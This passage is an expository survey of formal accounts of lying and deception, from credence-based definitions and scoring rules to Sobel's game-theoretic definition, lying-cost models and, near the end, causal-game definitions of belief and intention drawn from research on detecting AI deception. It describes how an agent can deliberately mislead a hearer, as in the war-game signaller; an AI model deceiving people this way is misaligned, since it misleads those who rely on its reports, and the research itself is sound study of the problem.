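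The comparative rule already counts that false forecast as a lie. Krauss argues against the rule with the case of a speaker who has a credence of 0.51 in what she says and expects an undecided hearer to move to 0.8. She leans very slightly towards her statement, but expects to leave him much further from her own view than he was before.

Krauss separates the damage a speaker expects to do from the damage she actually does, which lets the requirement handle speakers who are wrong about the world. A mechanic who has a credence of 0.9 that a car is sound, and sincerely says so, makes the buyer's beliefs less accurate if the car is unsound. But she expected to make them more accurate, so she has not lied. A speaker who accidentally tells the truth still meets the requirement, because she expected to do damage even though she did none.

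Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, gives three counterexamples, which carry over to the mechanic as follows.

| Her credence that the car is sound | The buyer's credence | She says | Does she expect him to become less accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | "It is sound" | No, because he is already as wrong as he can be |
| 0 | 0.9 | "It is sound" | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | "It is sound" | Yes, because he will become surer than she is |

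The mechanic in the top row is plainly lying, but she does not meet the requirement. The middle row differs only in the buyer's trace of doubt, which seems a poor reason to change the verdict. In the bottom row she is trying to tell the truth to somebody who agrees with her, yet she meets the requirement. Van Ditmarsch's riddle raised the same problem, because whether Anne lied shouldn't depend on Bill's number.

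A referee put a different case to Krauss. Suppose the mechanic's credence that the car is sound is 0.6 and the buyer's is 0.9. Given his evidence, the buyer won't go much below 0.6 whatever the mechanic says. She tells him that the car is unsound, to bring him closer to her own view. This is a lie under the comparative rule but not under the worse-off requirement. Krauss replies that the mechanic doesn't intend to deceive, so most definitions wouldn't count it as a lie either. She resembles Augustine's man who tells a distrustful traveller something false to keep him safe, and people who think that man lied will think she did too.

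Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, argues that a definition of lying has to fit the clear cases before it can explain what is wrong with them, and that Krauss reverses this order. If every lie is blameworthy in the same way, and some lies fail the worse-off requirement, then that requirement can't explain what makes lies blameworthy. Marsili treats the speaker with a credence of 0.51 as a borderline case that we can learn little from. On his own account, all lies break a norm of sincerity, more or less severely, and most are also attempts to deceive, which are worse the more damage the speaker expects. Separating insincerity from deception keeps what is plausible in Krauss's argument. A mechanic who flatly calls a car sound with a credence of 0.6 has misled the buyer about her confidence, and the buyer can blame her for that without saying that she lied.

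### What unsure speakers do to a hearer over time

The difference between lying and overstating may matter less to the hearer than to the speaker's reputation. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) adopts the comparative rule and simulates a hearer who learns from experience how far to trust a source.

A magician picks one of eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and flips it 500 times. He predicts each result beforehand. A player tries to work out which coin it is by updating on every flip and also on every prediction, weighted by her trust in him. After $x$ predictions, of which $x_1$ were right, her trust is

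$$\tau=\frac{x_1+1}{x+2}$$

Her trust in him, $\tau$, starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after three correct predictions, and falls to about 0.33 if the next seven are wrong. If the coin's chance of heads is $b$, she expects him to predict heads with probability $\tau b+(1-\tau)(1-b)$. At a trust of 0.5 she ignores him, and near 0 she believes the opposite of what he says.

Trpin and colleagues ran 363,000 simulations, 1,000 for each combination of three styles of lying, eleven degrees of inclination to lie and every coin. They conclude that partial lies, which a speaker tells without being certain that they are false, do more damage in the longer term than outright lies. They offer this as a hypothesis that experiments could test.

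Their formulas show how it can happen. Suppose the magician can foresee every flip and always predicts the opposite. The player's trust falls towards 0, she takes each prediction as evidence for the opposite result, and each one becomes nearly as informative as the flip itself. Now suppose he can't foresee the flips, and the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If he always predicts tails, he is right 30% of the time, and her trust settles near 0.3. By then she thinks he will say "tails" with probability $0.3+0.4b$, which rises with the coin's chance of heads, $b$. Every prediction therefore pushes her towards a higher estimate of $b$. Together with the evidence from the flips, this leaves her confident that the coin has a 0.8 chance of heads.

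If he sincerely predicts heads every time, her trust settles near 0.7, and the probability she gives to his saying "heads" is also $0.3+0.4b$, so she makes the same mistake. Trpin and colleagues report that a source who is 0.8 certain that a statement is true does almost as much damage as one who is 0.8 certain that it is false. They do not call the sincere predictions lies, but they accept that the result supports some of Krauss's worries about unhedged statements by unsure speakers.

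The player is harmed partly because she treats even the five-hundredth "tails" as new evidence. The magician always names the less likely side, so his statements after the first flip tell her nothing new. A hearer who noticed this pattern would be harmed less.

### A hundred sincere claims and one lie

A speaker can also meet a rule with every statement she makes and break it by joining them together. Suppose the mechanic inspects 100 parts of a car, and her credence that each one is sound is 0.99. She says of each in turn, "This part is sound." Every rule in the table calls her sincere. Then she says, "All 100 parts are sound." If the parts fail independently of one another, her credence in that is

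$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

Her credence that at least one part is unsound is therefore about 0.63, so the summary is a lie under the comparative rule, as it would be for any list of 69 or more parts. Under the threshold rule with a credence of 0.75, it becomes a lie at 138 parts. The same happens with a long enough list under any rule that allows sincerity with less than certainty, because her credence in the whole list keeps falling as the list grows. Krauss's requirement has the same difficulty if the buyer's credence in the whole list rises from near 0 to 0.8 when he hears the summary, because he ends up further from her credence of 0.37 than he started.

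One could accept the verdict, since the mechanic expects one of the 100 parts to be unsound and "all 100 are sound" misreports what she thinks. But then whether she has lied depends on whether she joined her claims with "and" or made them in separate sentences, even though the buyer can combine them himself. Philosophers call a version of this problem the paradox of the preface, after the author who stands by every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some of them must be wrong.

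If the parts were all sound or all unsound together, instead of independent, her credence in the summary would be 0.99 and there would be no conflict. A rule based only on the credence in each separate claim gives the same result in both cases.

Van Ditmarsch's logic avoids the problem because anyone in it who believes each of two claims also believes both together. But it does so by treating belief as certainty, and a mechanic who had to be certain before she spoke could say very little about a car. She could instead say how sure she is, for example that each part is very likely sound but that one or two probably are not.

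### "Probably", "perhaps" and 95%

Words such as "certainly", "probably" and "perhaps" convey a degree of confidence, so a speaker can use them to overstate or understate her own. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili measures insincerity by the gap between the confidence a speaker has and the confidence she expresses. If her credence is 0.75, then "certainly" overstates it by 0.25, and "perhaps", taken to mean 0.5, understates it by the same amount. Most people think worse of the overstatement. Marsili thinks this is because these words also change how firmly the speaker commits herself to the claim, and breaking a strong commitment is more serious than breaking a weak one.

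Marsili does not count every gap between a speaker's expressed and actual confidence as a lie. In one of his 2014 examples, Pablo has no idea whether it is raining in Madrid but says that it definitely is. He may mislead somebody, but he hasn't lied under the comparative rule, because he does not think it is more likely to be dry than raining. In another, Pablo is certain that it isn't raining but says "maybe it is raining". Marsili calls this misleading too, because Pablo suggests that it might be raining without asserting it. Both verdicts assume that "maybe" and "definitely" are not part of what Pablo claims. If "definitely" means that conclusive evidence exists, then in the first example Pablo has asserted something he believes is false.

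A stated probability is harder to treat as a mere tone of voice. Sobel imagines a weather forecaster whose expert information puts the chance of rain at 95%, but who reports a chance of 5%. Sobel would want to call this a lie but is not sure he can, because messages in his basic model are about the weather, and a 5% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and no rain. It may also be hard to document the forecaster's information. A single day's weather would not settle the matter, because it sometimes rains after an honest forecast of 5%.

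Sobel's remedy is to redefine the possible states as all the probability distributions over "rain" and "dry", with a message for each. The forecaster's state is then "95% rain, 5% dry". She reports a different distribution, so her message is a lie whether or not it rains.

The larger language can also help both parties. Sobel considers two states that are initially equally likely and a speaker who has good but imperfect evidence for one of them. If she can name only one state or both, "it is one or the other" is true but useless, and both parties may do better if she overstates her evidence and names the likelier state. If she can also say that one state is much more likely, she can be useful and honest at the same time.

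The remedy doesn't settle which probabilities the messages describe. If a forecast of 95% describes the forecaster's own credence, she can hardly make an honest mistake, just as the mechanic couldn't when her words were only about the test result. If it describes what the evidence supports, she can misread the evidence and sincerely give the wrong figure. Sobel's example, in which expert information "identifies" the chance, fits either reading. Taken strictly, the remedy also makes a forecast of 94% a lie when the right figure is 95%. It would be less strict if some messages named ranges, such as "about 95%", just as Sobel's original messages name sets of states.

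### Paying for the sincere number

A definition of sincerity can require the forecaster to report her credence, but it gives her no incentive to do so. A scoring rule can provide one by setting a penalty that depends on her report and on what then happens. The rule is proper if she minimises her expected penalty by reporting her actual credence.

Squared error is the standard example. Let $r$ be the probability of rain that she reports. Her penalty is $(1-r)^2$ if it rains and $r^2$ if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is $q$, the penalty she expects is

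$$q(1-r)^2+(1-q)r^2=(r-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

Her report doesn't affect the second term on the right, $q(1-q)$. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when $r=q$. So she does best, by her own lights, to report exactly what she thinks. With a credence of 0.7, her options include these:

| Report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
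| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Squaring the error is essential. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1. She would do best to claim certainty whenever she thought rain more likely than not.

Sincerity lowers a forecaster's expected penalty, but not always her actual one. If it does rain, a forecaster who claimed certainty gets no penalty and the sincere one gets 0.09. The difference can be much larger when the evidence misleads. Suppose Sobel's forecaster sincerely reports a 95% chance of rain and the day stays dry. Her penalty is about 0.90, while a colleague with the same evidence who lied and said 5% gets 0.0025. Given their evidence, though, the expected penalty was about 0.05 for the honest report and about 0.86 for the lie. A single day's penalty therefore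 doesn't show who was sincere, but a forecaster who wants a low penalty still has good reason to be sincere.

She must want that more than anything else she could gain from her report. Suppose the mechanic faces the same penalty for her stated probability that a car is sound, but earns a commission of 0.2 times that probability. If her credence is $q$, her best report is then $q+0.1$. With a credence of 0.7 she says 0.8, and a buyer who knows about the commission can subtract the 0.1, as buyers did with the inflated grades.

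Trpin and colleagues measure how inaccurate their player becomes by squared error, also called the Brier score, which comes from meteorology. Under this measure, each person expects her own credence to be more accurate than any other, as Krauss assumes. The measure also weakens one of Benton's objections, that the mechanic who agrees with her buyer is as much to blame as the liar if both expect to do the same damage. Suppose the truthful mechanic raises her buyer's credence from 0.8 to 0.85, and the liar raises his from 0.9 to 0.95. By squared error, the truthful mechanic expects to add 0.0025 to the buyer's penalty and the liar 0.0925. Even if the truthful mechanic made the buyer certain, she would expect to add only 0.04. Krauss can therefore hold that she is much less to blame, although the requirement still fails to separate her from liars.

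### When nobody can check the answer

A scoring rule needs an outcome. Nobody can wait to see whether a mechanic really does think a make of car unreliable, or whether a diner enjoyed a meal. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec proposed a way of scoring such answers against other people's answers. Each respondent gives an opinion and also predicts what share of the others will give each opinion. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

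$$\text{score for an answer}=\log\frac{\text{share who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average is a geometric mean, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions.

A respondent's own opinion is evidence about what others think, so she should not simply give the answer she expects to be popular. Suppose mechanics know that either 80% or 40% of them, with equal probability, consider a certain make of car unreliable. By Bayes' rule, a mechanic who considers it unreliable expects about 67% to agree with her, while one who considers it reliable expects 50% to consider it unreliable. Each therefore thinks that the others, on average, underestimate how common her own opinion is. If there are many respondents and the rest answer sincerely, the expected scores, using natural logarithms, are as follows.

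| Her opinion of the make | If she answers "unreliable" | If she answers "reliable" |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 0.05 | −0.28 |
| Reliable | −0.19 | 0.11 |

Both kinds of mechanic do best by saying what they think. This result requires respondents to share the same starting assumptions and care only about the score. Honest answering is also only one possible equilibrium. If every mechanic swapped the words "reliable" and "unreliable" in her answer and her predictions, the scores would be the same, as in Sobel's relabelled games.

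The calculation doesn't depend on how often the cars break down, so even if most mechanics are wrong about the make, each still gets the best expected score by reporting sincerely.

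## Deception as leaving the hearer with worse beliefs than the speaker could have given

Whether a speaker has deceived somebody depends on what the hearer ends up believing, not on the literal message. Sobel compares that belief with the beliefs that other messages would have given the hearer. Sobel also considers two simpler standards, but neither works. If every message that left the hearer less than certain of the actual state were deceptive, almost all speech would be. Requiring that the hearer give the actual state no chance would excuse a speaker whose hearer still thought it slightly possible.

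### Sobel's definition of deception

Let $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ be the credences that the hearer gives to the possible states after message $m$. When the actual state is $\theta$, the message $m$ is deceptive if the speaker could have sent another message $n$ such that

$$\mu(\cdot\mid m)=p\,\mu(\cdot\mid n)+(1-p)\,\rho$$

Here $p$ is at least 0 and less than 1, $\rho$ is a belief that gives $\theta$ zero probability, and the hearer would have given $\theta$ positive probability after $n$. The hearer's belief is therefore a mixture of the belief $n$ would have given him and a belief that rules out the truth. Equivalently, compared with $n$, $m$ lowers the odds of the actual state against at least one other state and raises them against none.

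Suppose there are two equally likely states, 0 and 1. In state 1 the speaker always sends B. In state 0 she sends B half the time and A the other half. A hearer who knows her strategy and hears B gives state 0 a credence of

$$P(0\mid B)=\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{0.5\times 0.5+1\times 0.5}=\frac{1}{3}$$

If he hears A, he is certain of state 0, because she never sends A in state 1.

| Actual state | Message | His credence in the actual state | His credence if she had sent the other message | Deceptive? |
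|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | 1/3 | No |
| 0 | B | 1/3 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 2/3 | 0 | No |

In the second row, the hearer's belief is a mixture of certainty in state 0, with weight 1/3, and certainty in state 1, with weight 2/3, so $p=1/3$ and $\rho$ is certainty in state 1. The accepted meanings of A and B don't affect how much the speaker has deceived him. In the second row, she has also lied if B means "the state is 1", but she has told the truth if B means "the state is 0 or 1".

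### Deceiving a hearer who knows the odds

The hearer in this example makes no mistake, because he knows how often the speaker sends B in state 0 and draws the right conclusion. To show that rational people could end up in this position, we need a reason for her to send B exactly half the time. Sobel gives one in an example he takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász, which the following numbers make exact.

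A seller knows whether her car is sound (worth 1) or unsound (worth 0). She earns 1 if she says "sound", but pays a fine of 3 if the car is unsound and an inspection reveals it. The buyer estimates the car's value and loses the square of his error. He can also pay for an inspection. Only he knows its cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3.

Suppose the seller calls half of the unsound cars sound. A buyer who hears "sound" and does not inspect makes an estimate of 2/3 and expects to lose 2/9. He therefore inspects if that costs him less than 2/9, which happens a third of the time. A seller who lies about an unsound car then expects a fine of 1, which equals what she earns by lying, so she has no reason to lie more or less often. If sellers lied more often, more buyers would inspect, and the expected fine would exceed the gain from lying.

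Of 1,000 cars, 500 are sound. Sellers call all of these sound, along with 250 of the unsound cars. Each buyer told "sound" has a credence of one third that his car is unsound, which matches the proportion of unsound cars among the 750. But each seller who called an unsound car sound could have made her buyer certain that it was unsound by saying "unsound", so she deceived him by Sobel's definition.

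Sobel contrasts his view with that of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who count a belief as false only if it is inconsistent with the hearer's prior information and the speaker's strategy. On their view, an equilibrium contains no false beliefs and therefore no deception, so the 250 sellers deceived nobody. This definition suits a buyer who wants to know whether he misjudged the market, but is less suited to one who has just paid too much for a particular car and wants to know whether its seller deceived him.

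Sobel's definition rules out deception in some equilibria. A speaker cannot deceive a hearer who ignores her, because every message leaves him with the same belief. She also does not deceive him in an equilibrium where each state has its own message, because he always learns the state. If the number of messages is finite, she can always avoid deceiving him by sending the message that leaves him with the highest credence in the actual state.

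### Exaggeration and silence

The sellers who added two points to every grade are lying without deceiving anyone, because buyers subtract the two points. Sobel calls this puffery and gives inflated letters of recommendation as another example. A buyer who sees a 10 can't tell which of the top grades the car deserves, but this isn't deception either, provided that the seller couldn't have told him more by using an unused grade. The seller of a car that deserves an 8 then has no way to tell him so, and under Sobel's definition, she deceives him only if she could have reduced his ignorance.

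Partial disclosure is the opposite case, in which a speaker deceives without lying. Suppose a mechanic has a perfect test but has used it on only half of her cars. She can prove a result by showing the certificate, but she cannot prove that she has no certificate. She shows every pass and keeps quiet about every fail. Of 1,000 cars, half of them sound, she shows 250 passes and keeps quiet about the other 750, of which 500 are unsound (250 that failed and 250 that she never tested). Her silence leaves the buyer with a credence of two thirds that the car is unsound. When she is hiding a fail, her silence is deceptive, because the certificate would have made him certain that the car is unsound. The deception works only because he can't tell whether she has a result. If he knew that she had tested every car, he would take silence to mean a fail.

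Yet her silence also raised his credence that the car was unsound from one half to two thirds, which is closer to the truth. Sobel considers a definition that compares the hearer's final belief with his starting belief, and on that definition she has not deceived him. He rejects it for two reasons. First, a hearer may end up worse informed than he began for reasons unrelated to the message, and the speaker would then count as having deceived him without influencing him. Second, outside equilibrium, every available message can leave the hearer worse off than he started, so the speaker could not avoid deceiving him.

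The choice of baseline also matters for signals among animals. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* (undated), a forum post, gives the hypothetical example of a predator that attracts its prey by copying their mating flashes. Once the prey have adapted, a flash is as likely to come from a predator as from a mate, and seeing one no longer shifts their beliefs in the wrong direction. The post raises the question of whether the flash is still deceptive. It isn't if the baseline is the prey's starting belief, but it is under Sobel's definition if the predator could have sent a signal that revealed it as a predator.

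### Damage and bluffing

Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the hearer to a decision that served him better in the actual state. Every false "sound" in the inspection example does damage, because a buyer who doesn't inspect overvalues the car, and one who does has paid to learn what he would have learned for free from the message "unsound". A doctor who withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis may deceive the patient without harming him. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 guidelines, a practice is deceptive only if it misleads consumers who act reasonably and has a material effect on them. Sobel notes that his definition of damage covers all these conditions, but his definition of deception does not.

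He also proves that deception and damage are closely linked for a hearer who has a single right action in each state and gains nothing from any other action. If a message deceives this hearer, some other message would have served him at least as well. If a message does not deceive him, there are values for the right actions under which it serves him better than any other message.

For other hearers, the definition seems to cover too much, as Sobel acknowledges. Suppose a car's grade is 2 and the seller can send either of two messages, which would leave the buyer with these credences:

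| Message | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The second belief gives 80% weight to the first belief and 20% to certainty in grade 3, so the second message is deceptive. But a buyer who only wants an estimate close to the true grade of 2 is better off with the second message, because it leads to an estimate of 1.8 rather than 1.5.

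Sobel's stricter notion, strong deception, avoids this. A message is strongly deceptive if another message would have moved the hearer's belief directly towards certainty in the actual state, leaving the odds among the other states unchanged. Such a move never harms a hearer who responds optimally, whatever he wants. The two notions are the same when there are only two states. With more states, the speaker will rarely have a message that moves the belief in exactly this direction, so a definition that required one would cover very few cases.

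An intermediate definition could use the order of the states and count a belief in grades 1 and 3 as closer to a true grade of 2 than a belief in grades 0 and 4. In a talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2024) proposed a family of definitions, each matched to a class of preferences. Under each definition, behaviour is deceptive exactly when it harms anyone with preferences in the matching class. On this approach, whether the second message deceives the buyer depends on whether he needs the exact grade or only a close estimate.

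The speaker's payoff matters only for bluffs. A bluff is a deceptive message that the speaker would do better not to send if the hearer already knew the state. The standard example is a large bet on a weak poker hand, which opponents would call if they could see the cards. The bet isn't a lie, because bets have no accepted meaning. In cheap talk, where messages don't directly affect payoffs, words have no effect on a hearer who already knows the state, so no message would be worse for the speaker than another. Cheap talk is therefore never a bluff on this definition, though it can deceive in equilibrium.

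Sobel also calls the seller's false message "sound" in the inspection example a bluff, which seems wrong by his own definition. A buyer who already knew the car was unsound would have no reason to pay for an inspection, so the seller could say "sound", earn her payoff of 1 and avoid the fine.

### The honest but mistaken mechanic

When the speaker knows the state, moving the hearer away from the truth is the same as moving him away from what she believes. For the mechanic whose test is 90% accurate, the two can differ. Suppose she always reports her result honestly, and an unsound car passes the test. Saying "sound" leaves the buyer with a credence of 0.1 that the car is unsound, while saying "unsound" would have left him with 0.9. If the state is the car's condition, she has deceived him by this definition.

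If the state is the test result, she has not deceived anybody, because the buyer learns that the car passed and ends up with exactly her credence. This reading fits Sobel's remark that accurate beliefs "reflect the Sender's information", and his advice to judge from the speaker's side when she and the hearer start from different beliefs. He also uses it to extend his definition of lying to speakers with imperfect information, but he does not work out deception for a speaker who can be wrong. Bertomeu and Cheynel's model includes such a speaker, and it builds on earlier work in which only lying is penalized.

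### Kartik's cost of lying

In Kartik's model, lying lowers the speaker's payoff by an amount that depends only on what is true and what she claims. The reduction grows faster as the lie gets bigger. It can represent fines after an audit, the trouble of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of saying untrue things.

Suppose the quality of a car, $t$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The buyer wants to estimate it exactly, and the seller wants his estimate to be too high by $b$. She claims a quality of $\rho(t)$ and pays $k$ times the square of her exaggeration. For as long as each quality has its own claim, the claims must satisfy

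$$\rho'(t)=\frac{b}{k\,(\rho(t)-t)}$$

This equation balances the seller's gain if the buyer thought the car slightly better against the extra penalty for claiming so. With $b=0.25$ and $k=1$, the seller of a car of quality 0.28 claims about 0.5, and the seller of one of quality 0.56 claims about 0.8. Each seller has to exaggerate to distinguish her car from slightly worse ones, but the scale stops at 1, so sellers of cars above about 0.66 all claim 1.

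The buyer sees a claim of 0.5 and correctly infers that the car's quality is 0.28. The seller has lied, and incurred a penalty of about 0.05 for it, but she has not misled him. If she had truthfully claimed 0.28, he would have inferred a quality of 0.11. By Sobel's definition, the truthful claim would have been deceptive, because the exaggerated claim would have led him to the correct quality.

Kartik notes that a psychological cost of lying might also depend on how the hearer interprets the message, but leaves that for future research. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) includes a version in which a lie has a cost for the speaker only if the hearer trusts it and is harmed by it. The cost is proportional to how much less the hearer gets than he would have got after the message that was best for him. This version treats damage in Sobel's sense as a cost to the speaker,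 but only when the speaker lies.

### A second cost, for deceiving

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, give the speaker both a lying cost and a deception cost. US securities law makes a similar distinction. A regulator can penalise a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, while damages in court usually depend on the loss the misstatement caused.

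Suppose a mechanic reports on a car whose true value is $\theta$, measured from the average car, so that an average car is worth 0. She has a noisy signal of the value, $s$. She also has to use the trade's grading rules, which don't fit every car. They may deduct points for scratched paint, for instance, even when she knows that it doesn't affect the car's value. The grade that the rules prescribe is $s+x$, where $x$ is the language noise, and she knows $x$. She reports $r$, the buyer comes to expect the value to be $P(r)$, and her payoff is

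$$P(r)-\frac{c}{2}\,(r-s-x)^2-\frac{e}{2}\,\big(P(r)-E(\theta\mid s)\big)^2$$

The first term is her gain from a higher belief. The second is the lying cost, which grows with the distance between her report and the prescribed grade. The third is the deception cost, which grows with the distance between the buyer's expectation and her own. Neither cost measures distance from $\theta$ itself.

An honestly mistaken mechanic can therefore incur neither cost. Let $\theta$, the error in her signal and the language noise each have a variance of 1. Half the variance in her signal is then noise, so she expects the value to be $s/2$. Suppose the car is average ($\theta=0$) but her signal is 2, so she expects a value of 1. The rules happen to fit this car ($x=0$) and prescribe a grade of 2. If she reports 2 and the buyer comes to expect 1, both costs are zero, although both people are wrong about the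 car. If she had instead led him to expect 0, he would have been right by accident, and she would have incurred a deception cost of $e/2$.

The deception cost also differs from Sobel's definition in that it doesn't compare the speaker's report with others she could have made. If the buyer ignores her and assumes the car is average, his expectation still differs from hers, and she incurs a cost for the difference, although by Sobel's definition she hasn't deceived him. The lying cost doesn't quite test sincerity either. A mechanic who corrects the grade for the scratched paint incurs it, although she has brought the report closer to what she believes.

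### Solving for the equilibrium

Both costs can be zero for an honest report, but not for the report that serves the mechanic best. Bertomeu and Cheynel look for an equilibrium in which the buyer's expectation rises by a constant amount, $\beta$, for each extra point in the report. Her best report then satisfies

$$\beta=c\,(r-s-x)+e\,\beta\,\big(P(r)-E(\theta\mid s)\big)$$

The left side is what she gains from adding one more point, and the right side is what she loses. If neither distance were above zero, she would lose nothing by adding another point, so she would add it. So whenever the buyer listens to her, her best report differs from the rules, from her own expectation, or from both.

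A rational buyer's expectation is right on average, so the last term in the same equation averages to zero, and the report exceeds the prescribed grade by $\beta/c$ on average.

To find $\beta$, Bertomeu and Cheynel combine her best report with Bayes' rule for the buyer and obtain

$$e\beta^2-(e\lambda-c\Delta)\,\beta-c=0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight the mechanic gives her own signal, and $\Delta$ is the variance of the prescribed grade divided by the variance of the true value. With all three variances at 1, $\lambda=1/2$ and $\Delta=3$. If both costs are also 1, the equation becomes $\beta^2+2.5\beta-1=0$, and its positive solution is about 0.35. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows change one cost at a time.

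| Lying cost $c$ | Deception cost $e$ | $\beta$ | Average exaggeration | Share of language noise in the report | Buyer's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.43 | 4.32 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

The last column is the variance of the true value given the report. It would be 1 if the buyer learned nothing and 0.5 if he learned everything the mechanic knows.

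Raising the lying cost makes the report less informative. She has to stay closer to the prescribed grade, which includes the deduction for scratched paint, and the buyer can't tell how much of the grade reflects the paint. Raising the deception cost makes the report more informative. She now wants his expectation to match hers, so she departs from the rules and leaves out most of the language noise. The buyer can then rely on the report more, which makes each extra point worth more to her, so she exaggerates more. He knows the average exaggeration and subtracts it. How much he learns depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the last two rows differ only in the exaggeration.

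As the lying cost shrinks towards zero, the report gets closer to revealing everything the mechanic knows, but her exaggeration grows without limit. At zero, this kind of equilibrium no longer exists, because her best report would always leave the buyer's expectation above hers by $1/e$, and a rational buyer can't be too optimistic every time. In the only remaining linear equilibrium, he learns nothing, although he can still learn something from reports that name only a range of values, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

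Someone setting the penalties would therefore not want to make the lying cost as small as possible, because the mechanic's expected costs would become very large. Bertomeu and Cheynel find that her expected total cost of revealing nearly everything is lowest when the deception cost is very high and the lying cost is moderate, which is 0.5 with these variances. Her expected total cost then approaches 0.5. They also consider a joint penalty that rises when a report is both untruthful and misleading, and is milder on lies that don't mislead. A high deception cost and a suitable joint penalty can bring the expected cost of nearly full revelation close to zero.

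These results assume that reports have no upper limit, so the mechanic never runs out of higher claims as Kartik's sellers do. They also assume that the buyer reads higher reports as better news, since there is a second equilibrium in which he reads them as worse news and she reports accordingly. Finally, they assume that he knows how much she gains from raising his expectation. If he doesn't, a high report could mean a good car or a mechanic with a large commission. A higher lying cost then reduces that confusion but puts more language noise into the report, so it may leave him better or worse informed.

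## Deception as intentionally causing a belief the speaker does not hold

Suppose a mechanic tells a young buyer that a car is "sick". She means that it is in poor condition, but he thinks she means that it is excellent and buys it. The word "broken" would have left him with a more accurate belief, so by Sobel's definition she has deceived him. But most people would say that he misunderstood her. She wanted him to know about the fault and had no idea that he would misunderstand.

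*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) starts from a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. If deception requires this intention, a mechanic who is misunderstood by accident has not deceived her listener. Some accounts drop the intention, but then they need another way to excuse her.

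Formal work on deception often leaves these ideas undefined. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. The logics of lying described earlier have a symbol for intention, but they don't explain what makes it true that someone intends something. The causal approach tries to explain this in terms of what an agent would do in different circumstances.

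### Belief and intention defined by behaviour

A causal game is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, which show what depends on what. Chance settles some of the variables, agents choose others, and the rest are the agents' payoffs. An agent's policy is a rule that assigns a choice to everything it might observe. Sahbane and colleagues restate three definitions from earlier work by Ward and co-authors:

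- **Belief.** An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim is false.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an effect of its policy if, were that effect guaranteed anyway, it would be content with a different policy.
- **Deception.** A speaker deceives a hearer about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the hearer's decision, the hearer falsely believes the claim, and the speaker does not believe it.

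The definition of intention separates what an agent wants from the side effects it expects. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

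An agent can also have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore allow a set of effects to be guaranteed together. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ is an alternative, the agent intends the effects $Y$ only if

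$$E_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;E_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

The left side is the agent's expected payoff from its own policy. The right side is its expected payoff from the alternative policy if the effects in $Y$ still turned out as they do under $\pi$. No smaller set of effects may satisfy the inequality. Without this restriction, the newsletter that Alice receives after donating would count as something she intended. Ward and colleagues also apply the restriction to circumstances, so an agent intends an effect only in circumstances where guaranteeing it is needed to make the alternative as good as the agent's own policy.

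Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own beliefs. For example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a game between a signaller and an opponent. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. The opponent sees the signaller's choice and then decides whether to attack.

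The opponent earns 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack. It also earns 1 if it is strong and defends, or if it is weak and retreats.

In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the signaller retreats. The table compares always defending with the honest policy of retreating when weak.

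| Signaller's policy | Payoff when strong | Payoff when weak | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if no attack were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Retreat when weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

A weak signaller loses 1 by defending but avoids losing 2 to an attack. If the opponent never attacked, the signaller would prefer the honest policy, which would yield 3.0 rather than 2.9. It therefore defends to prevent an attack. Under the more exact definition, it intends this only when it is weak, because a strong signaller defends under either policy.

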